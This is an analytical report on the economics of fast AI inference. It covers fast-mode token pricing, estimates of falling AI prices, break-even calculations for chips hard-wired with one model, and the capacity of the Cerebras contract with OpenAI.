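At launch, Anthropic priced the fast mode for Opus 4.6 at $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with the usual $5 and $25 (Willison 2026). It halved the fast prices until 16 February as an introductory offer. Prompts of more than 200,000 tokens cost more in both modes, up to $225 per million output tokens in fast mode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

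The premium then fell quickly. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, a blog post that quotes Anthropic's launch announcement, gives fast prices of $10 and $50, twice the standard rate, for the same advertised 2.5-fold speed-up. By late 2026, Anthropic's documentation also listed $10 and $50 for Opus 5, and $8 and $40 for the newer Opus 5.5. Opus 4.6 no longer has a fast mode, and fast requests to that model through Anthropic's own service run at standard speed.

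If costs rose smoothly along the curve above, a 2.5-fold speed-up would cost about 3.8 times as much to provide. Anthropic's price multiple was higher than this for Opus 4.6 and is lower for Opus 4.8. Charging only twice as much could still be profitable if standard prices are well above cost or if Anthropic's hardware has a flatter curve. Xie and colleagues believed that Opus 4.6 fast mode was Anthropic's most profitable product, but Anthropic doesn't publish its costs per token.

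A buyer can judge these prices by what it costs to save an hour of waiting:

price of an hour saved = 3,600 × extra price per token ÷ (1/standard speed − 1/fast speed)

For a 10,000-token answer from Opus 4.6, fast mode added $1.25 to the output price and cut the wait from 250 seconds to 100, so users paid $30 per hour saved. The table applies the formula to the speeds in the previous section. The standard speed for Opus 4.8 is calculated from fast mode's advertised speedup.

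| Model | Standard output price per million tokens | Fast output price per million tokens | Standard speed (tokens/s) | Fast speed (tokens/s) | Price of an hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, as advertised | $25 | $150 | 40 | 100 | $30 |
| Opus 4.6, after the service slowed | $25 | $150 | 40 | 70 | $42 |
| Opus 4.8 | $25 | $50 | 60 | 150 | $9 |

These figures leave out input tokens. Anthropic's fast mode raises the input price by the same multiple as the output price, even though it mainly speeds up writing, not the wait for the first token. The higher input price matters most for agents because their prompts are long. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding-agent runs at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open model. In the runs with the least reasoning, about 90% of the tokens were cached input, prompt text that the provider had already processed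 and could charge less for. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost. If an Anthropic bill had the same split, paying the fast price for both input and output would raise the cost of an hour saved with Opus 4.8 from $9 to about $17.

Even $56 an hour, the equivalent figure for Opus 4.6 at its advertised speed, is less than many companies pay a software engineer. But the comparison only holds if an engineer is waiting for the output. If an agent works overnight, finishing at 2 a.m. instead of 5 a.m. saves nobody any time. The Decoder reports that Anthropic recommended fast mode for live debugging and quick rounds of code changes, and standard mode for long autonomous runs.

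### How much buyers want speed

Xie and colleagues use their own firm, SemiAnalysis, as evidence that customers will pay for speed. In April 2026, 80% of the firm's AI spending, which peaked at a rate of $10 million a year, went to Opus 4.6 fast mode. When Anthropic released the more capable Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many SemiAnalysis engineers refused to switch. Xie and colleagues conclude that once a model is good enough, developers prefer faster tokens to smarter ones.

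This is weak evidence about the wider market. SemiAnalysis is one company, it uses AI unusually heavily, and its staff write about inference speed for a living. The share of spending also overstates how often they chose fast mode, because each fast token cost six times as much. If the remaining 20% went to standard Opus 4.6 with a similar mix of input and output, only 40% of the tokens were fast:

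(0.4 × 6) ÷ (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.8

If the rest went to cheaper models, the share of fast tokens was lower still.

OpenAI's trouble meeting demand for Ultrafast is better evidence because it involves many customers, but a shortage also depends on how much capacity OpenAI has. Anthropic's price cuts are harder to interpret. Fast mode may have become cheaper to run, or too few customers may have been willing to pay six times the standard price.

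### The price of a given level of ability

Providers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, or a smaller one that does the old model's work for less. Measuring how fast prices fall therefore requires deciding which models are equally good, and the three main estimates use different methods to do so.

| Estimate | What it holds constant | Period | Fall in price per year |
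|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Performance on tasks, by the cheapest route | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, on models with the best scores for their cost | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Estimated ability, across all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. It estimated this by finding the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token limits. Its earlier work considered only the price per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price fell more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025.

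*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price at the time. This counts the extra tokens that reasoning models use, which a comparison of prices per token misses. The study estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. Its estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but this came from only 13 observations, and its uncertainty range included no fall at all. Costs fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

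To try to separate the causes, they also looked at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. On the science questions, the cost of a given score on these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing this by about 1.4 for cheaper hardware leaves a factor of about 3.2, which they attribute to better algorithms, including training and model design. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts this estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, although its author considers it much lower than other measures of progress in efficiency. If the estimate is right, hardware has contributed far less to cheaper AI than software has. At this rate, a chip that cut the cost of inference tenfold would match about two years of algorithmic progress.

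Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much slower decline. He combined 21,024 posted prices with an ability score for each model, estimated from results on 64 benchmarks. He then used a hedonic regression, a method economists also use for computers, to estimate how the price of a given ability changed from month to month. The quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The posted price of an individual model fell by only about 7% a year, so nearly all the decline came from new models. Half of the decline occurred in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when two small versions of GPT-5 did. The quality-adjusted price didn't fall from January to July 2026.

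Part of the disagreement comes from which models each estimate follows. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues look at the cheapest way to get a certain result, while Zhu's index averages over the whole market, including models that few people have reason to buy. But this can't explain all of it. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, its price fell by 37% a year for a level in the middle of the January 2025 range and 57% for one in the top quarter, both far below a fivefold fall. The estimates also cover different periods, and prices may have fallen faster in 2023 and 2024.

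Zhu's result is also sensitive to the benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models but slowed the estimated price decline to about 30% a year. The price index depends on the distances between models on the ability scale, which can be wrong even when the ranking is right. The estimates from Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues are more relevant to a buyer willing to switch to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's is closer to what official price statistics are meant to measure.

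### The price of a finished task

The cost of a task is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the price of each token. Gundlach and colleagues show how the two can move in opposite directions. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many, reaching that score costs ten times more. They estimate that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. So a company that keeps using an adequate model for the same task pays less each year, while one that always uses the best model can pay more.

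Higher spending also accounts for some of the apparent progress. With cost held constant, scores on the science questions improved about half as fast. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering, possibly because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each answer more expensive.

It's less clear how the price of completed work has changed across the whole market. Zhu reported a trend in the price per task in the first version of his paper, in August 2026, but withdrew it in the November revision. He had measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and applied them to all the earlier months. In the revision, every estimate of the per-task trend is compatible with either a rise or a fall. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest at some level of performance, so they can't confirm or refute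 the 13-fold figure.

The price of a task can also be judged against what a person would charge. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, modelled how often AI systems complete tasks of different lengths, and how often they do so within budgets ranging from a quarter to one thirty-second of the human cost. As tasks got longer, the systems were less likely to succeed, but successful runs were more likely to fit the budget. A long task can therefore use far more tokens than a short one and still cost less relative to human labour.

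Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's related worry that the cost of running models could hold back adoption for a long time. Developers increasingly improve their models by having them use more computation on each answer, and unlike the cost of training, this cost recurs with every use. Epoch AI responds that any particular ability quickly gets cheaper, so an answer that is too expensive now may be affordable within a year or two. Gundlach and colleagues' results support both points, since the newest abilities keep getting more expensive while older ones get cheaper.

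### Whether cheaper tokens raise total spending

When a resource becomes cheaper to use, people sometimes use so much more of it that total spending rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, which William Stanley Jevons described for coal. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the idea to AI and claims, without measurements, that every tenfold cut in cost expands the market more than tenfold.

Spending on AI has risen as prices fell. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures include training as well as inference, so they are only a rough guide to how much customers use.

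Suppose, unrealistically, that falling prices caused all of Anthropic's growth. The strength of the response, which economists call the price elasticity of demand, would follow from

growth in spending = (fall in price)^(elasticity − 1)

A fourfold rise in spending and a 13-fold fall in price give an elasticity of about 1.5. With Zhu's 1.7-fold fall, the elasticity is about 3.7. Both are above 1, which means that price cuts increase total spending. But both figures assume that lower prices caused all the growth in spending. Models also became able to do work that earlier ones couldn't do at any price, so the true elasticity is probably lower. Zhu's index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026, when spending on AI was still growing quickly. If the index is right, better models and the spread of agents explain that growth better than cheaper tokens do.

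Some evidence suggests that buyers respond to price when choosing between models. For 56 models sold through OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell sevenfold a year when he counted each model equally, and 21-fold when he weighted them by use. The difference is consistent with customers moving to the models that offered the most for their money, although the two estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap. The estimates don't show whether those customers spent more in total.

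None of these figures separates fast tokens from slow ones. Anthropic cut the price of fast mode from six times the standard price to twice, while the advertised speed-up stayed the same. That comes closer to a test of the demand for speed. If spending on fast mode rose after the cut, customers bought more than three times as many fast tokens as before. Some of that increase would have come from customers switching from standard mode, where the same work cost half as much.

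## When does a chip for one model pay for itself?

Some of a hard-wired chip's masks, trial wafers and tests serve only one model, which adds a fixed cost that programmable chips avoid. The chip recovers this cost by making each token cheaper, so whether it pays for itself depends on how many tokens the model generates before a better one replaces it. For a small model on an existing chip platform, running 20 cards for a year could be enough to recover the cost. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, the fixed cost is probably between $30 million and $350 million, and providers have withdrawn some leading models within a year of release. Small models with a steady use are therefore a better fit for hard-wiring.

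### The break-even formula

break-even tokens, in millions = fixed cost per model ÷ (cost per million tokens elsewhere − cost per million tokens on the hard-wired chip)

The fixed cost of a chip starts with the masks. In 2022, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* put a full set at over $10 million for a 7-nanometre process and expected about $40 million at 3 nanometres. Start-ups that SemiAnalysis had worked with spent $50 million to $75 million in total on a 7-nanometre chip, including design and software. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* estimates the total one-off cost of its 5-nanometre design at $38 million for a model with 8 billion weights, $353 million for 671 billion and $462 million for a trillion.

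Taalas should pay far less for each new model because it changes only two masks. It hasn't published the cost, but if a set of 60 masks costs $10 million and each mask costs the same, two cost about $330,000. The calculation below uses $1 million to allow for trial wafers and testing.

The silicon itself is cheap. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) gives a price of $15,000 or more for an advanced wafer. About 63 chips of the HC1's size fit on one, so at $15,000 each costs about $240, or $480 per working chip if half fail.

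The Kaitchup gives a cost of $0.0075 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1, while Cerebras charged $0.10 for the same model in February 2026. An HC1 card generates 61 million tokens an hour, so that cost works out to 46 cents an hour, or about $16,000 over four years. Electricity would account for about $800, and the remaining $15,000 or so is a plausible amount for the card and its share of a server.

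The table also compares the HC1 with a GPU that serves many users slowly. In the ideal case from the first section, an A100 with a full batch generates 22,000 tokens per second, which costs about $0.038 per million tokens at $3 an hour. Real GPUs do worse, so this comparison favors the GPU.

| Fixed cost | Alternative | Saving per million tokens | Break-even tokens | HC1 cards busy for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
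| $1 million (two new masks) | Cerebras, $0.10 | $0.093 | 11 trillion | 20 |
| $1 million (two new masks) | Ideal GPU, $0.038 | $0.030 | 33 trillion | 61 |
| $38 million (new chip) | Cerebras, $0.10 | $0.093 | 411 trillion | 770 |
| $38 million (new chip) | Ideal GPU, $0.038 | $0.030 | 1,250 trillion | 2,330 |

The break-even point varies 38-fold with the fixed cost but only about threefold with the alternative the chip is compared with. A company that reuses one platform for many models can therefore break even in quite small markets, while a company that designs a chip for a single small model needs that model to be very popular. If the cards are busy only half the time, the operator needs twice as many as if they were always busy.

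The table also assumes that a card works for four years. If the model becomes useless after one year, the card's price has to be recovered in that year, and the cost per million tokens rises from $0.0075 to about $0.029. Breaking even with the ideal GPU in the $1 million case then takes about 200 cards instead of 61. GPU owners don't have this problem because a GPU can run the next model.

### A very large model

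The Hardwired-Neurons estimate of $353 million applies to a model the size of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Taalas's method could be much cheaper. Its simulation of R1 uses 30 chips, so at $1 million each the fixed cost would be $30 million. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as customising chips for it. By that ratio, customising chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million, about the price of two new masks for each of 30 chips. The simulation seems to assume larger chips, which may need a newer process with more expensive masks.

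According to The Kaitchup, the simulated system writes a million tokens for 7.6 cents. The example in the previous section put GPU tokens at $0.14 per million when each user gets 25 tokens per second and $4.17 at 260, though possibly for a model of a different size. With a fixed cost of $353 million, the break-even points are

353 million ÷ (0.14 − 0.076) ≈ 5,500 trillion tokens, for slow service

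353 million ÷ (4.17 − 0.076) ≈ 86 trillion tokens, for fast service

The hard-wired system needs 64 times fewer tokens to break even on fast service than on slow service, but a GPU also generates far fewer fast tokens per hour. To break even, the system has to replace about 30,000 GPUs for a year in the slow case and 14,000 in the fast one. With a fixed cost of $30 million, those numbers fall to 2,500 and 1,200. For large models too, the break-even point depends more on the unknown fixed cost than on the speed customers want.

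The Hardwired-Neurons paper estimates that running GPT-OSS 120B on eight hard-wired systems would cost $186 million over three years, or $275 million with a new set of weights each year, compared with $530 million on 10,000 H100s. This result depends heavily on one GPU measurement, which puts each H100 at only 45 tokens per second. An H100's memory would allow about 1,700 tokens per second even for a single request, because the model uses 4 of its 128 experts at a time and a GPU therefore reads only about 2 GB per token at 4 bits.

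If an H100 generated 450 tokens per second, matching the eight hard-wired systems would take about 4,400 GPUs and cost $236 million. The hard-wired systems would still be cheaper if the model stayed the same for three years, but more expensive if it changed every year. Either way, the operator would need enough customers to use 2 million tokens per second.

### When the alternative gets cheaper

These sums hold the cost of the alternative constant, but the price of any given ability falls every year. If it falls by a factor of r per year and demand stays steady, the most that a hard-wired chip can ever save is

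total saving = yearly bill at the model's release × r^(−delay in years) ÷ ln r

The delay is the time from the model's release to the first working chips. The formula assumes that hard-wired tokens cost nothing and that the chip runs forever, so real savings are smaller. The table shows how large the model's monthly bill on programmable chips must be at release for the hard-wired chip to pay for itself. It uses the fastest and slowest price declines from the previous section, Epoch AI's 13-fold and Zhu's 1.7-fold per year.

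| Yearly fall in price | Delay | Total saving, in months of the release-date bill | Monthly bill needed, $30 million fixed cost | Monthly bill needed, $353 million fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 2 months | 3.1 | $10 million | $116 million |
| 13-fold | 6 months | 1.3 | $23 million | $272 million |
| 1.7-fold | 2 months | 20.7 | $1.4 million | $17 million |
| 1.7-fold | 6 months | 17.4 | $1.7 million | $20 million |

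The largest AI companies could meet even the highest of these figures for a very popular model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spends over $3 billion a month on computing, though this includes training. A smaller provider could justify a large hard-wired model only if the fixed cost is low or prices fall slowly. Delay matters most when prices fall quickly. In that case, waiting six months instead of two loses more than half of the possible saving.

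### Two months from weights to cards

Bajic says Taalas can turn a previously unseen model into hardware in two months. The Next Platform describes this as the time from receiving the weights to having working cards, using a process Taalas developed with the manufacturer TSMC. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* calls it a "model-to-silicon design cycle", which could refer to the design work alone.

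Two months is plausible for a first batch if the factory keeps part-finished wafers in stock. A SemiAnalysis reader with experience on chip-design teams commented that factories often hold wafers before adding the metal wiring, which makes wiring changes quicker and cheaper. The reader also warned that the lowest metal layers on advanced processes need such fine masks that changing them costs nearly as much as a full new set of masks. The Hardwired-Neurons design avoids this by putting the weights in layers 8 to 11, above the expensive ones. Taalas hasn't said which two layers it changes.

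The claim leaves out some of the steps between a model's release and its use by customers. The operator first has to compress the model to a few bits per weight and check that its answers are still good enough, which matters because the HC1 lost quality. A large order may have to wait for factory capacity. After manufacture, thousands of chips still need testing, packaging and mounting on cards, and the servers need installing.

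An error means the chip must be revised, and SemiAnalysis reports that each revision of an ordinary chip, with new masks, wafers and packaging, takes a few months. Intel's Ice Lake server chip needed six revisions and launched more than two years after it was first powered on in December 2018. Taalas has an easier task because most of its circuit stays the same, but its two masks can also change the path that data takes through the chip, so a new type of model could bring new errors.

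Some sceptics of the claim think the fastest realistic turnaround is about six months, but they don't give a breakdown. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* says that designing, testing and scaling up a chip takes many months and often years, but this is about chips in general. Taalas's second model seems to have missed its spring 2026 date by months, though this may be because the company chose the model late or changed its plans.

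### How long models stay in use

According to Epoch AI, the median model to top its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026 stayed there for about seven weeks. If a chip hard-wired with the top model took two months to make, it would usually arrive after a better model had come out.

Providers keep selling models for much longer than that. The table uses the release and retirement dates that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their own developer services.

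| Model | Released | Retired | Months on sale | Months left after a 2-month delay | Months left after a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | 4.5 | 2.5 | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 | 20 | 16 |

Customers usually start moving to a successor well before the old model is retired, so each model's period of heavy use was shorter than its time on sale. The company that owns a closed model decides when to retire it, so it could keep the model on sale longer to make a chip worthwhile.

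Open models can last longer because no single company can withdraw them. Cerebras was still selling Llama 3.1 8B in February 2026, 19 months after its release, and was still advertising speeds for Llama 3.3 70B in October 2026, when it was nearly two years old. Neither was close to the best available model by then, so customers apparently had work that an older model did well enough.

The Next Platform argues that major releases are becoming less frequent and that users grow attached to particular models. Epoch AI's seven-week figure gives little support to the first claim. There is some support for the second, since engineers at SemiAnalysis stayed with Opus 4.6's fast mode when a more capable but slower model came out. Techzine expects model progress to slow, partly because of new laws and the industry's own calls for restraint. Slower progress would help fixed chips more than any cut in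 mask costs, since a longer life also gives the cards more time to earn back their price.

### Ways around obsolescence

LoRA adapters need no new silicon, but they can't give a small model the abilities of a much larger one, and they share the chip's memory with the KV cache. Adapters of width 16 for all of Llama 3.1 8B's main weight tables contain about 42 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they need 84 MB of SRAM, as much as the KV cache for 640 tokens. One adapter is manageable, but ten adapters for ten customers would take up as much space as 6,400 tokens of conversation, close to the most the HC1 could hold if it were all SRAM.

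A developer could also keep the same basic design for years and change only the weights. The Hardwired-Neurons paper estimates that changing the weights would cost $44 million for GPT-OSS 120B, about a quarter of the $184 million for the first chips. The new model must have the same number of layers and the same dimensions, which developers often change when they improve a model. The paper leaves such changes for future work. Techzine reports that Google is working on a compromise called Frozen v2, which hard-wires parts of the Gemini architecture. A chip with a fixed architecture and loadable weights could run new versions of a model, but it would keep much of the memory traffic that full hard-wiring removes.

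The most promising use is a small model, hard-wired into a chip, that drafts tokens for a larger model running on GPUs. The larger model checks every token, so an old or heavily compressed draft model slows the service but doesn't lower the quality of its output.

A draft model can still go out of date, though. In the earlier example of speculative decoding, drafting four tokens at a time on a GPU made the service 2.4 times as fast when the large model accepted 80% of them. A chip as fast as the HC1 would draft all four in about a quarter of a millisecond instead of 4 milliseconds, raising the speed-up to 3.3 times. But if the large model changes and accepts only 60% of the old chip's drafts, the speed-up falls to 2.25 times, slightly below the 2.4 times from an up-to-date draft model on a GPU.

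An operator could train a new adapter to bring the drafts closer to the new model. The standard method also requires both models to use the same vocabulary of tokens, and a new large model may use a different one. The draft chip also needs its own KV cache, so a chip like the HC1 could draft from only the latest part of a long coding session. Given these limits, replacing the draft chip often is the better plan, and it may be affordable at around $1 million per small model.

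### Devices, robots and voice

A fixed model suits a product that people replace every few years and whose task changes little. falkai's *AI baked into silicon* suggests hearing aids that interpret sound, blood pressure monitors that discuss their readings, and factory machines that explain their faults. Such products could work offline and keep private data on the device. The post also notes that manufacturers may welcome a model they can't update, because it gives customers a reason to buy next year's device.

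Li estimated the cost of a chip for consumer devices made on an old 28-nanometre process. A chip for a model with 1.1 billion weights would cost $52 at volumes above 100,000, and one for a model with 7 billion would cost $165. At 10,000 units, both costs rise by $212, to $264 and $377, which implies a fixed cost of a little over $2 million. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's figure of more than $1 million for a 28-nanometre mask set. Spread over a million devices, the fixed cost would add only about $2 to each.

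Li expects only 10 to 20 tokens per second in practice, which is still faster than people read. The speed is limited because the device's ordinary processor would have to handle the attention step. The larger model needs eight chips in one package, and their total area would more than double under less optimistic assumptions about wiring. Li modelled the design and built a small prototype on reprogrammable hardware, but did not make a chip.

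Taalas's chip is a poor fit for portable devices in its current form. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) describes an initial hope of using it in robots, abandoned because Taalas designed it for 2.5 kW servers. Including its share of the server's power, an HC1 card uses only about 0.015 joules per token, while Li's whole system would use at least 0.35. But a chip of 815 mm² drawing 200 watts is too big and too hot for a small device, even if it needs only milliseconds to answer. A large robot might carry one, but probably wouldn't need so many tokens per second.

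An ordinary GPU already replies quickly enough for a voice assistant. A 30-token answer takes 0.75 seconds at 40 tokens per second. The small Llama produces one in 0.08 to 0.13 seconds on one H200, depending on the speed test, and in 0.002 seconds on the HC1. Once the answer takes about a tenth of a second, most of the delay comes from the network and the software that recognises and produces speech. A hard-wired chip would help a voice service mainly by lowering its costs or letting it work offline.

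Speed also can't make up for a model's limited ability. When CNX Software asked the chip's chatbot for a 100-page book about the meaning of life, the chatbot returned only a 14-chapter outline, in 0.064 seconds.

### Flaws found after manufacture

Developers regularly find problems in models after release, such as prompts that get around safety training. On a programmable chip, the operator can load corrected weights the same day. With a hard-wired model, the operator can add an adapter, filter inputs and outputs, or stop using the chip. Adapters and filters may deal with a narrow fault, but a broad one would require new masks and new chips, and the old chips would be worthless. A data centre can move its customers to GPUs in the meantime, but a company that had sold a million hearing aids with the chip inside would have to recall them or leave the flaw in place.

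falkai compares such devices with open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor how people use them or withdraw access. The comparison has limits. Nobody can copy a chip over the internet, and the cheapest chips would hold the least capable models, so falkai worries less about weapons than about disinformation. Someone could buy a few thousand cheap devices, remove the safeguards and run a propaganda campaign from them.

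The adapter memory makes this risk harder to manage because it is the easiest way both to repair a model and to tamper with it. A maker can lock the memory, but that also prevents repairs. It can instead accept only updates that carry its digital signature, which works as long as nobody breaks the protection. falkai concludes that thorough safety testing has to come before manufacture. But each month of testing delays the chip's first savings, and when the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, a one-month delay loses about a fifth of everything the chip could still save.

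## How much fast inference capacity is being built?

In the largest published order for fast inference hardware, Cerebras has contracted to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity by 2028. OpenAI was probably using only about 30 MW of it in the third quarter of 2026. If OpenAI also installs a gigawatt (GW) of its own Jalapeño chips, the total would be about 1.75 GW, or roughly 2% to 7% of the world's inference capacity in 2028, depending on how much everyone else builds. Cerebras currently has enough chips but too few buildings with electricity to run them.

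### OpenAI's contract with Cerebras

OpenAI and Cerebras signed the agreement in December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) cited unnamed people who valued it at more than $10 billion. Cerebras later gave a figure of more than $20 billion. According to Xie and colleagues, who cite the prospectus for Cerebras' share listing, Cerebras will install the machines in stages from 2026 to 2028, and OpenAI will pay for each stage for three to four years, extendable to five. OpenAI also has an option to order another 1.25 GW. That option runs through 2030, according to the news site Claw Times, which relays CNBC's reporting on the prospectus.

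Companies state these deals in megawatts because the electricity supply limits how many machines a site can run. A Cerebras wafer draws about 25 kW, so if all the power went to the wafers, 750 MW would run

750,000 kW ÷ 25 kW = 30,000 wafers

This number would be lower if the 750 MW includes cooling and other equipment. It would also be lower with the newer CS-4 system, whose wafers each draw nearly twice as much power but do more work. Xie and colleagues estimated that about 40 wafers, together drawing a megawatt, could serve 256 simultaneous requests to a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, the whole contract would support about 192,000 simultaneous requests. It could support several times as many agents, since an agent needs the wafers only while it is generating text.

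At the end of 2025, Cerebras reported a backlog of $24.6 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. The backlog overstates what OpenAI is paying for computing itself, because Cerebras also counts OpenAI's reimbursements for rent, electricity and security as revenue. According to Claw Times, Cerebras expected to earn only 15% of the backlog, about $3.7 billion, in 2026 and 2027. The rest would come later, partly because OpenAI pays for each stage over several years.

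### How much of it is running

Cerebras acknowledged in its quarterly report to the US securities regulator that, by the end of September 2026, it had supplied OpenAI with less capacity than agreed, according to the German article *Cerebras Quartalszahlen* (2026). The delays could continue into 2027. OpenAI has been earning credits for them since 1 October, and each day of delay shortens the period for which it must pay for the late capacity. Cerebras' finance chief described the credits as relatively small, and the company has subtracted the expected credits from its backlog.

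Cerebras' revenue gives a rough idea of how much capacity was running. According to Prior (2026), in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*, OpenAI accounted for 34% of Cerebras' third-quarter revenue, which was $210.8 million. If the whole backlog at the end of 2025 came from the 750 MW contract, and each stage lasts three to four years, then

$24.6 billion ÷ 750 MW ÷ 3 to 4 years ≈ $8 million to $11 million per MW per year

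0.34 × $210.8 million × 4 quarters ≈ $287 million per year

$287 million ÷ ($8 million to $11 million) ≈ 26 to 35 MW

This is about 4% of the contract, or 1,000 to 1,400 wafers. The estimate assumes that every megawatt costs the same and that OpenAI paid for nothing else. It is also an average over the quarter, so capacity at the end of September may have been somewhat higher. But OpenAI's capacity is very unlikely to have been in the hundreds of megawatts.

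Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* reports that Cerebras expected cloud revenue to stay roughly flat in the fourth quarter because it lacked data-centre space. A little new capacity was due in December and much more during 2027.

Cerebras has contracted 700 "gross" megawatts for delivery by the end of 2027, including sites in Norway and Finland, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours*. This figure is for data-centre power, probably including cooling, rather than installed machines. If cooling and other equipment take a quarter of it, about 525 MW would be left for computing. The 700 MW has to serve all of Cerebras' cloud customers, so adding it to OpenAI's 750 MW would count much of the same capacity twice.

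### Dependence on one customer

Xie and colleagues attributed essentially all of Cerebras's $24.6 billion backlog to OpenAI. *Cerebras Quartalszahlen* cites a more cautious estimate that OpenAI accounted for over half of the $26.1 billion backlog at the end of September. The backlog grew by $1.5 billion in the nine months between these figures, while Cerebras earned about $0.6 billion in revenue, so new contracts probably added only around $2 billion. If Xie and colleagues are right about the earlier backlog, OpenAI still accounted for around 90% of the later one.

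OpenAI has also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest and could become a major shareholder. It waives the interest on any part of the loan that Cerebras repays in computing capacity or hardware. If the supply agreement ends for almost any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay everything it owes at once. Cerebras also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy 33.4 million shares at a set price of almost nothing. OpenAI receives most of these rights only as Cerebras delivers capacity, and some only if OpenAI expands the deal to 2 GW. Xie and colleagues calculate that OpenAI could end up with as much as 12% of the company.

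These terms give OpenAI a reason to want Cerebras to succeed, but they don't protect Cerebras if OpenAI runs short of money. In early December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was running nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter revenue target. Cerebras' shares fell almost 18% the next day, to $105.36. The company had gone public in May at $185 a share, raising $6.4 billion according to Converge Digest, and the price had briefly passed $386. A lower share price makes it more expensive for Cerebras to raise money for new machines, though it doesn't cancel any orders.

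Cerebras may need a lot of money because it pays for the machines before OpenAI pays to use them. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one CS-3 system and its cache server cost about $450,000. At that price, 30,000 systems would cost $13.5 billion, not counting buildings. Cerebras had $7.8 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, confirmed that it was considering ways to raise more.

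New customers will reduce the dependence, but slowly. Oracle plans to run Cerebras hardware in its own data centres and offer an inference service from summer 2027. Microsoft signed a cloud agreement in November 2026, with details to follow in 2027, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters*. Neither company has said how many megawatts are involved. Amazon is also a Cerebras partner, but in December it unveiled its own competing inference chip, Trainium3SR.

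### Nvidia, Jalapeño and Taalas

Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq in December 2025 was worth a reported $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. The price shows that Nvidia expects a large market, but we can't work out from it how many machines will be built. Nvidia presented the Groq 3 chip at its GTC conference in March 2026 and was shipping the first production racks in December. Its technical description of the racks covers their design and expected performance but not how many customers have ordered. A customer would need at least seven racks just to hold a model as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so even several hundred racks would support fewer than a hundred copies.

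In June 2026, OpenAI said it would deploy its own chips "at gigawatt scale", in data centres with Microsoft and other partners, starting that year. It gave no date for reaching a gigawatt. The plan covers several generations of chips, so part of that gigawatt may come from Jalapeño's successors. At 700 watts per chip, and assuming the rest of the system and the cooling together use another 700 watts per chip, a gigawatt would run about 700,000 chips. Shan and colleagues expected most of Jalapeño's production in late 2027.

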